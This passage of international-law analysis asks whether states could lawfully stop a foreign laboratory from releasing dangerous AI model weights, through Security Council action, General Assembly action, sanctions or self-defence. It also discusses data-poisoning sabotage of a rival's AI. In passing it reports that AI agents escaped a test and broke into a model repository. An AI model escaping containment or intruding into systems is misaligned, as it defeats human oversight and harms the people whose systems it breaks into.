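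Whether the laboratory is private also matters much less, because the Council can order R to restrain a company without deciding whether the company's conduct is attributable to R. R cannot object that AI policy is its own affair. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

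The Council can act on weaker evidence of danger than the plea of necessity requires. It needs only to judge that a threat exists, and it can respond to one that may take years to develop. But such a finding does not make R a wrongdoer, so it gives A no claim to compensation if somebody later misuses the model.

### How far "threat to the peace" has stretched

In 1945 most governments would have understood a threat to the peace as the prospect of war between states, but the Council later applied the term more broadly. In April 1966 it found that oil shipments to Rhodesia, where a white minority had declared independence from Britain, could prolong a threat to the peace, and it called on Britain to stop the tankers, by force if necessary. In 1977 it found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat. In 1992, at the Council's first meeting of heads of state and government, its members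 declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could also threaten peace.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace and did not single out a state or a group. It ordered every government to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge, with no end date. A Council committee still monitors governments' compliance.

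Resolution 1540 of April 2004 is the closest precedent for R's case. The Council had recently learned that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a private network selling nuclear technology. It found that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was itself a threat to the peace, and was particularly concerned about proliferation to terrorists and other non-state actors. This finding did not depend on any particular plot. A makes the same argument about the weights, that spreading a dangerous capability to unknown people is a threat in itself.

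In September 2014, after Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa, the Security Council called the extent of the outbreak a threat to international peace and security in Resolution 2177. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution. A state seeking Council action over released AI weights could cite it to show that an epidemic can meet Article 39 even if no army is involved. But the outbreak was already happening, and the resolution imposed no sanctions and mostly asked governments to send help and lift travel restrictions.

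The Council has also held back. In July 2020, after the United States and China had argued for more than three months about mentioning the World Health Organization, it said only that COVID-19 was "likely to endanger" international peace and security. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflicts, although 12 of the 15 members supported it. India also voted against the draft, arguing that climate policy belonged in a forum where all states took part, and R's ally could make the same argument about AI.

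The Council could therefore legally treat the release of R's model as a threat to the peace without stretching the phrase much further than it did in 2004. But it has done little to prepare for such a finding. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, concludes that the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped".

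### Whether Resolution 1540 already covers weights

A might not need a new vote if Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, already applies to R's model. The resolution's first paragraph forbids states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop or acquire biological weapons. This closes the gap in the Biological Weapons Convention's clause on assistance. If the laboratory is an organ of R, A can argue that publishing a tool that R knows is useful for making such weapons is a form of support.

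R would answer that the paragraph concerns support for people attempting to make a weapon, and that R has no such person in mind. On a strict reading, a state does not support terrorists by publishing something everyone can use. A's reply would be stronger if R knew that a particular group was waiting for the model.

If the laboratory is private, A would have to rely on the third paragraph, which requires states to control "related materials", including their export. The resolution defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the weapons and that are covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists. The weights might well meet the first condition, but no multilateral arrangement lists them. The Australia Group, an informal body of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports, lists some technology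 but exempts information in the public domain. A could add the weights to its own control list, but the natural reading is that each state enforces its own list, so this would not bind R.

The Council later came a little closer to the problem when it encouraged states, in Resolution 2325 (2016), to control intangible transfers of technology and access to information useful for weapons of mass destruction. This wording fits a file download fairly well, but it does not create a duty. None of these resolutions covers the model's usefulness for cyberattacks unless the attacks involve weapons of mass destruction.

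Even if R did breach Resolution 1540, A could not use force to enforce it. When the Council adopted the resolution, Britain, one of the sponsors, said that the text did not authorise enforcement against states or against non-state actors in another country's territory, and that any such action would need a new decision.

### What a resolution on dangerous models might contain

A general resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 might find that the uncontrolled spread of AI models able to give non-state actors material help with weapons of mass destruction is a threat to the peace. It would order every state to make developers test models above a certain capability, and to prevent the release of the weights until the tests were complete. States would report to a committee, and those without their own evaluators could ask for technical help. Many states would probably vote for the resolution only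 if it included a clause protecting research and peaceful use.

The threshold would be the hardest part of a resolution to write. Resolution 1540 could borrow lists that treaties and export-control groups had developed over decades, but governments have no agreed list of dangerous AI capabilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that states need common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Without these, a resolution would either let each state set its own threshold, so that R could set one just above its model, or ask an expert body to set one for all states. The obvious candidate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, but governments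 set it up to provide evidence and might not want it to decide what they may publish.

A resolution about R alone would be simpler. It could name the model, order a delay and state what happens if the laboratory publishes anyway. It would not need a definition that covers future models, and it would avoid the strongest objection to Resolution 1540.

### Legal limits on the Council

Critics object that the Council was never meant to be a legislature. A treaty binds only the states that join it, whereas the Council's 15 members bound every state when they adopted Resolutions 1373 and 1540. During the debate on 1540, India warned that the Council was taking over a legislative role that the Charter does not give it. Pakistan raised similar concerns but voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously. Supporters argued that terrorists could exploit the gap in the law during the years it would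 take to negotiate a treaty. Supporters of a rule on AI could make this argument more forcefully, because laboratories release new models every few months. The objection still has political weight, because most governments have no seat on the Council and would have no vote on a rule that their own companies had to follow.

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the international tribunal that was trying him. The tribunal's appeals chamber rejected this in 1995, because the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples of what the Council may choose. But it also held that, although a threat to the peace is largely a political concept, the Council must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter when it finds one. A finding that R's model endangers the peace would easily pass this test if it rested on a serious evaluation.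 A finding against a harmless model that competed with a permanent member's companies might not, though R would struggle to find a court with jurisdiction to rule on it.

Courts have been more willing to protect individuals. In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets without giving reasons. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because Kadi had no chance to answer the accusations or have a court review them. The court had no power to annul the Council's decision, but it refused to let EU law carry out that decision in breach of fundamental rights. The Council has since appointed an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list.

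The *Kadi* ruling would matter if the Council froze the assets of the laboratory's directors. The main evidence would be an evaluation of how the model helps with biological weapons, and A would not want to publish the details. European judges might still insist on seeing enough of the evidence to test the claim. An order to take down the weights would raise fewer such problems, because the Council would not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

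### The votes on a resolution against State R

Suppose A, B and C draft a resolution that finds a threat to the peace, orders R to stop the release and imposes a chip embargo if it does not. They can easily get a meeting, because setting the agenda is a procedural matter that requires nine votes and that no member can veto. In 2014, the Council put human rights in North Korea on its agenda over the objections of China and Russia.

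The embargo is a substantive decision, so R's ally can veto it even if the other 14 members vote in favour. If the ally abstains, nine votes in favour are enough, because the Council has long held that an abstention is not a veto, a practice the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. The ally may not need its veto. If any seven members, permanent or elected, abstain or vote against, the draft can get only eight votes, and the ally avoids the embarrassment of blocking a safety measure alone.

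A's position would be even worse if R were a permanent member. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but this rule does not apply to votes under Chapter VII, so R could veto sanctions against itself. China, the home of Moonshot AI, and the United States are both permanent members, and companies in both countries publish weights.

A permanent member may vote for sanctions against its own ally. China has a defence treaty with North Korea, yet it voted for every round of sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme from 2006 to 2017, usually after persuading the United States to soften them. R's ally might also fear that terrorists anywhere could use the model against it. A's best chance would be a draft limited to a short delay and an independent evaluation. But cooperation over North Korea did not last. In May 2022 China and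 Russia vetoed new sanctions that the other 13 members supported, and in March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored the existing sanctions.

Since April 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it. The ally would have to explain its veto to every UN member, which makes a veto politically harder but does not overturn it. The debate might also come too late in R's case, since the laboratory could publish the weights first.

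### The Council's record on AI

The Council first discussed AI formally in July 2023, under a British presidency. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The Council held its second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, under a US presidency. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the meeting to oppose "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that members also met informally, beginning with a session that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023.

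South Korea made AI the main event of its Security Council presidency in September 2025. By then the American position had hardened. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in remarks to the Council. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* interprets those remarks as an attempt to minimise the role of international bodies.

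On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term on the Security Council, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The four members recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and promised to keep following how AI affects peace and security, but they took no position on how to govern the technology. An analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributes this caution to divisions over whether the Council should play any part in governing AI. The statement is not binding, and France was the only permanent member to join it.

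The meeting closest to R's case took place on 23 September 2026, when France convened ministers to discuss AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into the model repository Hugging Face. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent".

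France made nearly the argument that A would need, saying that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Liberia, an elected member, took a similar view. Its ambassador said the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence, but should also avoid overregulation, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports.

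*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by two correspondents for China's state news agency, summarised the other European positions. The French foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. Britain's foreign secretary said that countries would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

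The United States opposed international control. Kratsios said that fast progress was no reason to pause, and warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington could still support a resolution against R as a single measure against a dangerous foreign model, while rejecting general rules. It would probably be wary of the precedent, though, because another government could later ask the Council to stop an American release.

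China's position would make an embargo on R difficult in a different way. Fu told the Council that countries have the right to choose their AI technology, products and services, and objected to exclusive blocs that force others to take sides. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) adds that Fu encouraged open-source development but also called for a determined fight against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. A could try to base a resolution on that call to fight misuse. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that in the November debate Fu again warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers.

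The company executives who spoke in September also disagreed about openness. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face saw a greater danger in powerful AI controlled by only a few companies and countries, and called for wider use of open-source tools, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Delangue could cite Hugging Face's response to the July attack, and R would surely remind the Council of it. The company defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

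By the end of November 2026, the Council had not adopted a resolution devoted to AI or found that any AI system or release was a threat to the peace. Even softer texts were difficult to agree on. In September the Council was preparing its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks that included new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation judges that the permanent members lack the consensus even to create a dedicated AI body or agenda item, and recommends adapting the Council's existing tools. It also argues that repeated debates can help to form customary law. That may be true of phrases that nearly everyone endorses, such as human control over weapons, but it is much less likely for open weights, on which states in the debates mainly disagree.

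### Going to the General Assembly

If R's ally used its veto, A could turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, the Assembly may take up a threat to the peace when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. Nine members of the Council, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice. The United States and its allies devised the procedure to get around Soviet vetoes during the Korean War, and in 1951 the Assembly recommended an embargo on shipping arms, oil and other strategic goods to China.

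The Assembly can only recommend, so it could not oblige State D to take down the weights. The 1950 resolution also lets it recommend force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and R's release would be at most a threat to the peace. Lawyers disagree about whether a recommendation of sanctions could excuse a state for breaking a treaty to follow it. The safer view is that it could not, because Article 103 gives priority to Charter obligations and a recommendation creates none. A recommendation could still help A argue that most states regard the release as careless, which would support a due diligence claim.

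A would also have to win the vote. General Assembly recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. On 25 November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* describes the split. The draft needed only a simple majority in committee. Abstentions don't count as votes, so it passed with 58% of the 136 votes cast, but a two-thirds rule would have required 91 votes. A resolution penalising a country for sharing a free model would be more divisive, especially among developing countries that rely on such models.

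### Regional bodies and implied authorisation

A regional organisation might act more quickly. Article 53 of the Charter forbids such bodies to take "enforcement action" without the Council's authorisation, but in practice this restricts force much more than sanctions. When the Organization of American States imposed sanctions on the Dominican Republic in 1960, the Soviet Union asked the Council to approve them, hoping to establish that such sanctions required its approval. The Council merely took note of them. A, B and C could therefore coordinate an embargo through a regional body, but that body could not release them from duties they owed R unless R was a member and had accepted its powers.

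Regional bodies have sometimes used force first and gained the Council's approval later. The West African organisation ECOWAS sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990 without authorisation, and the Council commended its efforts in 1992. R's ally would have good reason to prevent such approval, and a government that bombed a laboratory in the hope of receiving it later would be acting unlawfully in the meantime.

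A government can also claim that the Council has already authorised force by implication. The United States and Britain argued this when they invaded Iraq in March 2003. Resolution 678 had authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area, and Resolution 687 had set the terms of the ceasefire, including disarmament. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Britain argued that the breach revived the 1990 authorisation.

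Most international lawyers rejected the argument. When the Council adopted Resolution 1441, the American ambassador assured members that it contained no "hidden triggers" for force, and Britain gave a similar assurance. In confidential advice on 7 March 2003, Britain's Attorney General, Peter Goldsmith, wrote that a second resolution would be the safest legal course. Ten days later, after the attempt to get one failed, Goldsmith told Parliament that the existing resolutions were enough. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2010 that the existing resolutions were not enough.

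A would have an even weaker case, because the Council has never authorised force over AI, so there is no earlier authorisation to revive. The argument over Iraq has also made resolutions harder to obtain. Russia and China later insisted that sanctions resolutions on Iran and North Korea refer expressly to Article 41, so that nobody could read them as permission to attack. R's ally would probably want the same wording, and might also want a sentence ruling out force. If A refused, the ally would have a defensible reason to veto the resolution.

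### The disputed return of UN sanctions on Iran

Even a resolution that passes may not settle what states must do. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with six powers and the European Union. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which lifted its earlier sanctions but included an unusual safeguard known as snapback. If a participant in the deal reported serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could use its veto to stop them from returning.

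The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's other 14 members considered it no longer a participant, and no sanctions committee resumed work. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, made their own notification, saying that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was far above the agreed limit. On 19 September only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay them for six months also won only four votes. According to the three European states, the sanctions returned on 28 September.

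Russia and China replied that the notification was void, because the European governments had not followed the deal's procedure for disputes and had failed to keep their own promises to Iran. In October both joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. The European Union put its sanctions back in force, and Türkiye froze the assets of listed Iranian companies and officials. Russia said that it would not comply. The Council's sanctions committees work by consensus, so Russia and China can also obstruct the monitoring. A shipping company or bank now has to decide which governments' reading to follow, and the answer may depend on where it does business. (American and Israeli strikes on Iran had raised separate questions about self-defence that June.)

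The European case was much stronger than the American one five years earlier, and more governments acted on it. Yet two permanent members could still give Iran a legal argument and a way to keep trading. A, B and C are unlikely to have authority as clear as Resolution 2231. If they relied on a disputed reading of Resolution 1540 or a recommendation by the General Assembly, more governments would probably ignore them. Partial compliance would also achieve less against R than against Iran, because an arms embargo that most suppliers obey still makes weapons scarcer and more expensive, while an order to take down weights achieves little if one country with good internet connections lets its companies keep the files online.

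## Self-defence against a release of weights

Without the Security Council's authorisation or R's consent, A can lawfully bomb R's laboratory only in self-defence, under Article 51 of the UN Charter. A would have to show that publishing the weights is an armed attack, or at least makes one imminent. It would also have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, and Article 51 would require it to report the strike to the Council immediately.

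### What counts as an armed attack

The Charter does not define an armed attack, and the concept has long been debated (Graham, 2024, *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*). The main authority is again *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States argued in that case that its operations defended Nicaragua's neighbours, chiefly El Salvador, whose rebels it accused Nicaragua of arming.

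The International Court of Justice (1986) reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. An invasion by regular troops qualifies. So does sending armed bands across a border, if its "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack had regular troops carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" does not qualify.

Supplying weapons does not meet this test. The court found that arms had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels between July 1979 and early 1981, but it was not satisfied that Nicaragua's government was responsible. Even if the government had been responsible, the court said, the flow would not have been an armed attack on El Salvador, even at its peak. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support may still be an unlawful threat or use of force, or an unlawful intervention. By the same reasoning, the United States had used force against Nicaragua by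 arming and training the contras, but not by merely giving them money.

The British judge, Robert Jennings, dissented because he thought that supplying arms could be an important part of an armed attack when combined with other kinds of involvement. Critics of the ruling say it leaves a state unable to respond lawfully with force to a neighbour that equips its enemies. But the ruling remains the leading statement of the law, and a state that relies on a looser test should expect others to cite it in reply.

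The judgment also allows a state to use force on another's behalf only if the victim has declared that it was attacked and has asked for help. El Salvador did both, but only long after the American operations had begun. If somebody used R's model to attack B, A could not decide for itself to go to B's defence.

### Giving a dangerous tool to everyone

A weight release is more like supplying arms than invading. It may be worse in one respect, since a government can stop sending rifles but cannot stop people from copying a file. In most other respects it is less like an attack. The arms that passed through Nicaragua went to a known group that was already fighting El Salvador's government. R's laboratory would give its model to everyone, including A's own hospitals and security researchers, and would not know who meant to misuse it. If arming rebels during a war is not an armed attack, it is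 hard to see how publishing weights could be one.

The court applied its scale and effects test to armed operations, whereas publication does not injure anyone until somebody else acts. A therefore could not meet the test just by arguing that a pandemic could kill more people than an invasion. Buchan, a professor of international law at Reading, treats causation as a requirement of the ban on force itself. To count the deaths from a later attack as effects of R's conduct, A would have to show that R sent the attackers or was substantially involved in what they did, and making a tool available to the whole world is not involvement in any particular attack.

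*Oil Platforms* (2003) raises a further difficulty. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it, and noted that nothing showed the alleged minelaying was aimed specifically at the United States. Lawyers dispute whether an armed attack must always have a particular target, since mines can sink ships even when laid without one. If a particular target is required, releasing weights to everyone could not count as an armed attack.

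The answer would change if R used publication as cover for its own attack. Suppose a military institute in R trained a model to disable A's power grid, gave it to a group that had already bombed A, helped the group choose targets, and then posted the weights online to hide the connection. R would be substantially involved in whatever the group did next. But A's claim would rest on that help, and would be just as strong if R had never published the weights.

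Somebody who downloads the model may one day use it to commit an armed attack. According to Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, most states would accept that a cyber operation triggers self-defence if it kills people or causes significant damage to property. Deliberately spreading a disease could meet the same standard. The use of an AI model would not matter, because the test depends on the attack's effects. A would then have a right to defend itself against the attackers, but R would be a lawful target only if it shared responsibility for the attack.

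### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging a rival's AI

In *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen analyse whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's development of AI. They concentrate on data poisoning, in which a saboteur secretly corrupts the data used to train a model. They are concerned with strategic competition. China has said it intends to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they expect this to affect the economic and military balance between states.

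*Attacking Big Data*, an Articles of War summary of a longer chapter, first considers whether China's own conduct would justify a forcible response. It concludes that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. It also concludes that in most cases this development is not a prohibited intervention, because a country that trains better models gains an advantage over its rivals without coercing them. An unlawful intervention by China might have allowed the United States to defend its sabotage as a countermeasure.

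Corn and Jensen find American sabotage easier to justify. They think data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force, so the United States would not need to claim self-defence. They point out that states have long practised sabotage in peacetime. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, German agents destroyed two million tons of war materials at the Black Tom depot in New York harbour. In the early 1980s the United States is said to have let the Soviet Union obtain doctored software that led to a pipeline disaster. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has publicly called it one.

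Sabotage that falls short of force could still be an unlawful intervention, depending mainly on the saboteur's aim. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's decisions, or to take away one of its government's powers, that might be coercion. The data's source and its value at that stage of development also matter. Corn and Jensen find little or no state practice on coercive cyber interventions and would judge each operation separately. They conclude that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself and that a carefully designed operation might break no rule at all, though they say they are not recommending one. France and the African Union, which take a strict view of sovereignty, would reject that conclusion.

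Their argument about armed attack applies even more clearly to State R. A government that develops powerful AI for itself might use it against a rival, whereas R is giving its model to everyone, including State A. R is also not coercing A, because it seeks nothing from A in return for cancelling the release.

Corn and Jensen's more permissive view of sabotage is harder to apply. R's laboratory has already finished training, so poisoning the training data would be useless, and A would have to lock the weights or block the upload. Either operation would override a specific decision to publish, which looks more coercive than slowing years of research, especially if the state owns the laboratory. Corn and Jensen also do not ask whether a state must protect others from third parties who use a published model. Such a duty would weaken R's complaint of intervention.

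### From the *Caroline* to the last window of opportunity

Even if publication is not an attack, A might argue that an attack will follow and that it may defend itself before then. This argument usually starts with the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River at night, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the test and said Britain had met it.

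Governments and lawyers disagree about how much of this right survived the Charter, which speaks of an attack that "occurs". The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, as reported by Middle East Eye, identifies three positions. Some hold that a state may respond only to an attack that has already happened. Others also allow anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an imminent attack. A third group would permit preventive self-defence against dangers that may mature later, particularly threats to a state's existence, but Milanovic says most international lawyers consider this legally untenable. In 1986 the International Court of Justice expressly left open the question of imminent attacks because neither side had raised it. Senaratne and Mahingoda point out in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold* that the court has not endorsed anticipatory self-defence since then.

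Those who accept anticipatory self-defence disagree about what "imminent" means. On the traditional view, the attack must be about to happen. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office, proposed a broader approach in a set of principles on attacks by non-state groups. He would consider how immediate the threat is, how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender is likely to have another effective opportunity to act with less harm to bystanders. Under his principles, an attack can be imminent even if its location or exact form is uncertain, as long as there is a reasonable and objective basis for expecting it. British, American and Australian government lawyers have since endorsed these factors.

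The factor about later opportunities has developed into the "last window of opportunity" test, under which a state may strike if waiting would make it lose the chance to defend itself effectively. Michael Schmitt, one of the best-known writers on military law, defends this test in Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* and says that the United States adopted it well over a decade ago. The version in the Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber operations that Schmitt edited, also requires that the attacker be clearly committed to launching the attack, a condition that people who invoke the test sometimes neglect.

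Even with that limit, the test has little support among governments. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts at most four states that have explicitly called it lawful and 120 that have explicitly rejected it. The larger number relies on a joint statement by the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mainly developing countries, which is not the same as 120 separate legal opinions. But those who say that custom has changed have to prove it, and four states would not be enough even if all the others had stayed silent.

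Preventive self-defence has even less support. In its 2002 security strategy, the Bush administration argued for acting against threats before they were fully formed. But Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) notes that the US government has never adopted this theory as its legal position, and relied on Security Council resolutions when it invaded Iraq. The claims about Iraq's weapons were also wrong. Senaratne and Mahingoda recount that investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion.

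### Whether an irreversible release changes the test

The case for treating A's 30 days as a last window starts from the purpose of the imminence rule, which is to make force a last resort. If an attack is a year away, there is normally time for diplomacy, better defences or a strike later, when the danger is clearer. A release removes the option of a later strike, because within a day the weights may spread from a known laboratory to thousands of machines whose owners nobody can identify.

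A could also use the standard objection to preventive war in its own favour, because the objection depends on there being time to try other measures. A panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote in 2004 that states with good arguments for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, and that if the Council refused, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and for returning to the military option. An essay reposted by iranians.global quotes the passage against Israel's strikes on Iran. The panel's assumption that there would be time looks wrong in R's case, because once the weights are public, they can no longer be contained and there is no single government to deter.

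Lawyers have defended strikes on nuclear programmes on similar grounds. An analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argued that Israel could treat June 2025 as its last feasible opportunity to strike because an Iranian nuclear weapon would be nearly impossible to defend against once fielded. A could say that its own position is worse because an anonymous user of R's model, unlike a government with a bomb, might expect to escape retaliation.

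A's argument is weak because the last chance to prevent a capability from spreading is different from the last chance to stop an attack. As far as anyone knows, nobody has decided to attack A or made plans to, and perhaps nobody ever will. R does not wish to harm A either, so the Tallinn Manual's requirement of a committed attacker is not met. After the release, A still has the defences that would count against a plea of necessity, and its police can arrest people preparing an attack.

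Bethlehem's factors lead to much the same result. A can point to the possible scale of the harm and to the loss of a later opportunity. It cannot show that an attack is close, estimate the probability with any confidence or identify a continuing pattern of armed activity. Defenders of the 2025 strikes on Iran had more facts to cite. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE that applies the factors to Iran relies heavily on years of violence by groups that Iran supported.

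A's argument would also permit force in many other cases, because many kinds of dangerous knowledge are hard to recall once they spread. Under it, a state could bomb a university before it published a virus's genome, or an airfield before scientists left to advise a foreign weapons programme. R could use the same reasoning against A if A's own companies planned to publish something R considered dangerous. The evidence would often be a technical evaluation held by the state that wanted to strike, and other governments would have to take its word.

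A's argument is better read as a reason to change the law, or for the Council to act quickly, than as a description of current law. Scholars who want a looser rule sometimes acknowledge that they are proposing a change. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard propose letting advanced AI systems authorise force against threats that are not yet imminent, because they expect such systems to predict events far better than people can. They call the proposal highly provocative and accept that the law does not generally permit such force now.

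### What Osirak shows about preventive strikes

States have applied these rules mainly to nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence and said Iraq intended to make bombs there. It also made an early version of the last-window argument, saying it had to strike before the reactor started up because bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

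The Security Council rejected the claim 12 days later. *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, and the Council's voting record shows that all 15 members, including the United States, voted in favour. The resolution imposed no sanctions, but a unanimous finding of illegality by governments on both sides of the Cold War is strong evidence of how states understood the rule.

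The American position was less clear than the vote suggests. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), the United States saw no evidence of a planned Iraqi attack and considered that a state's military capacity to destroy another does not by itself justify defensive force. That reasoning would defeat A's claim. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that the United States objected solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. If that was the only objection, A's claim might succeed after a serious attempt at negotiation.

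Israel also destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and few governments protested. A could draw little support from the lack of protest. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike until 2018, so at the time other states had no legal claim to accept or reject.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Articles of War's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) lists the targets as nuclear infrastructure, ballistic missiles, air defences and senior military leaders, and records that Iran claimed a right of self-defence in return. The United States bombed the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 21 June, according to Articles of War's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* (2025).

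Israel was slow to give a legal justification for its attack on Iran. The Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* noted soon after the attack that the Israeli military had called it pre-emptive but had mentioned neither self-defence nor Article 51. Israel wrote to the Security Council on 17 June, but Orakhelashvili (2025), in *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran*, describes the letter as sparse on legal detail.

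Most lawyers who commented thought the strikes were unlawful. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that Israel had the burden of proving an armed attack and could not, and that the American justification also failed because it depended on Israel's claim. Milanovic called Israel's operation "almost certainly illegal". International law scholars signed a petition, published by Völkerrechtsblog, rejecting preventive self-defence as a justification. An essay published by the Israel Democracy Institute suggests instead that Israel might have been continuing an existing conflict with Iran and the armed groups it supports, in which case it would not need to show that a new attack was imminent.

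Governments were more divided than lawyers. The Non-Aligned Movement condemned the strikes. Several Western states were more cautious, and Just Security lists the United States, France and Germany among those that reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Governments can affirm that right without saying that these strikes were a lawful use of it, and they often choose such wording to avoid giving an opinion.

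A much larger campaign began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's leaders, missiles, navy and nuclear programme. The campaign killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Middle East Eye reports that Israel's defence minister again spoke of a pre-emptive strike. In a letter to the Security Council on 10 March, the United States claimed to have taken "necessary and proportionate actions" in its own defence and in the collective self-defence of Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*).

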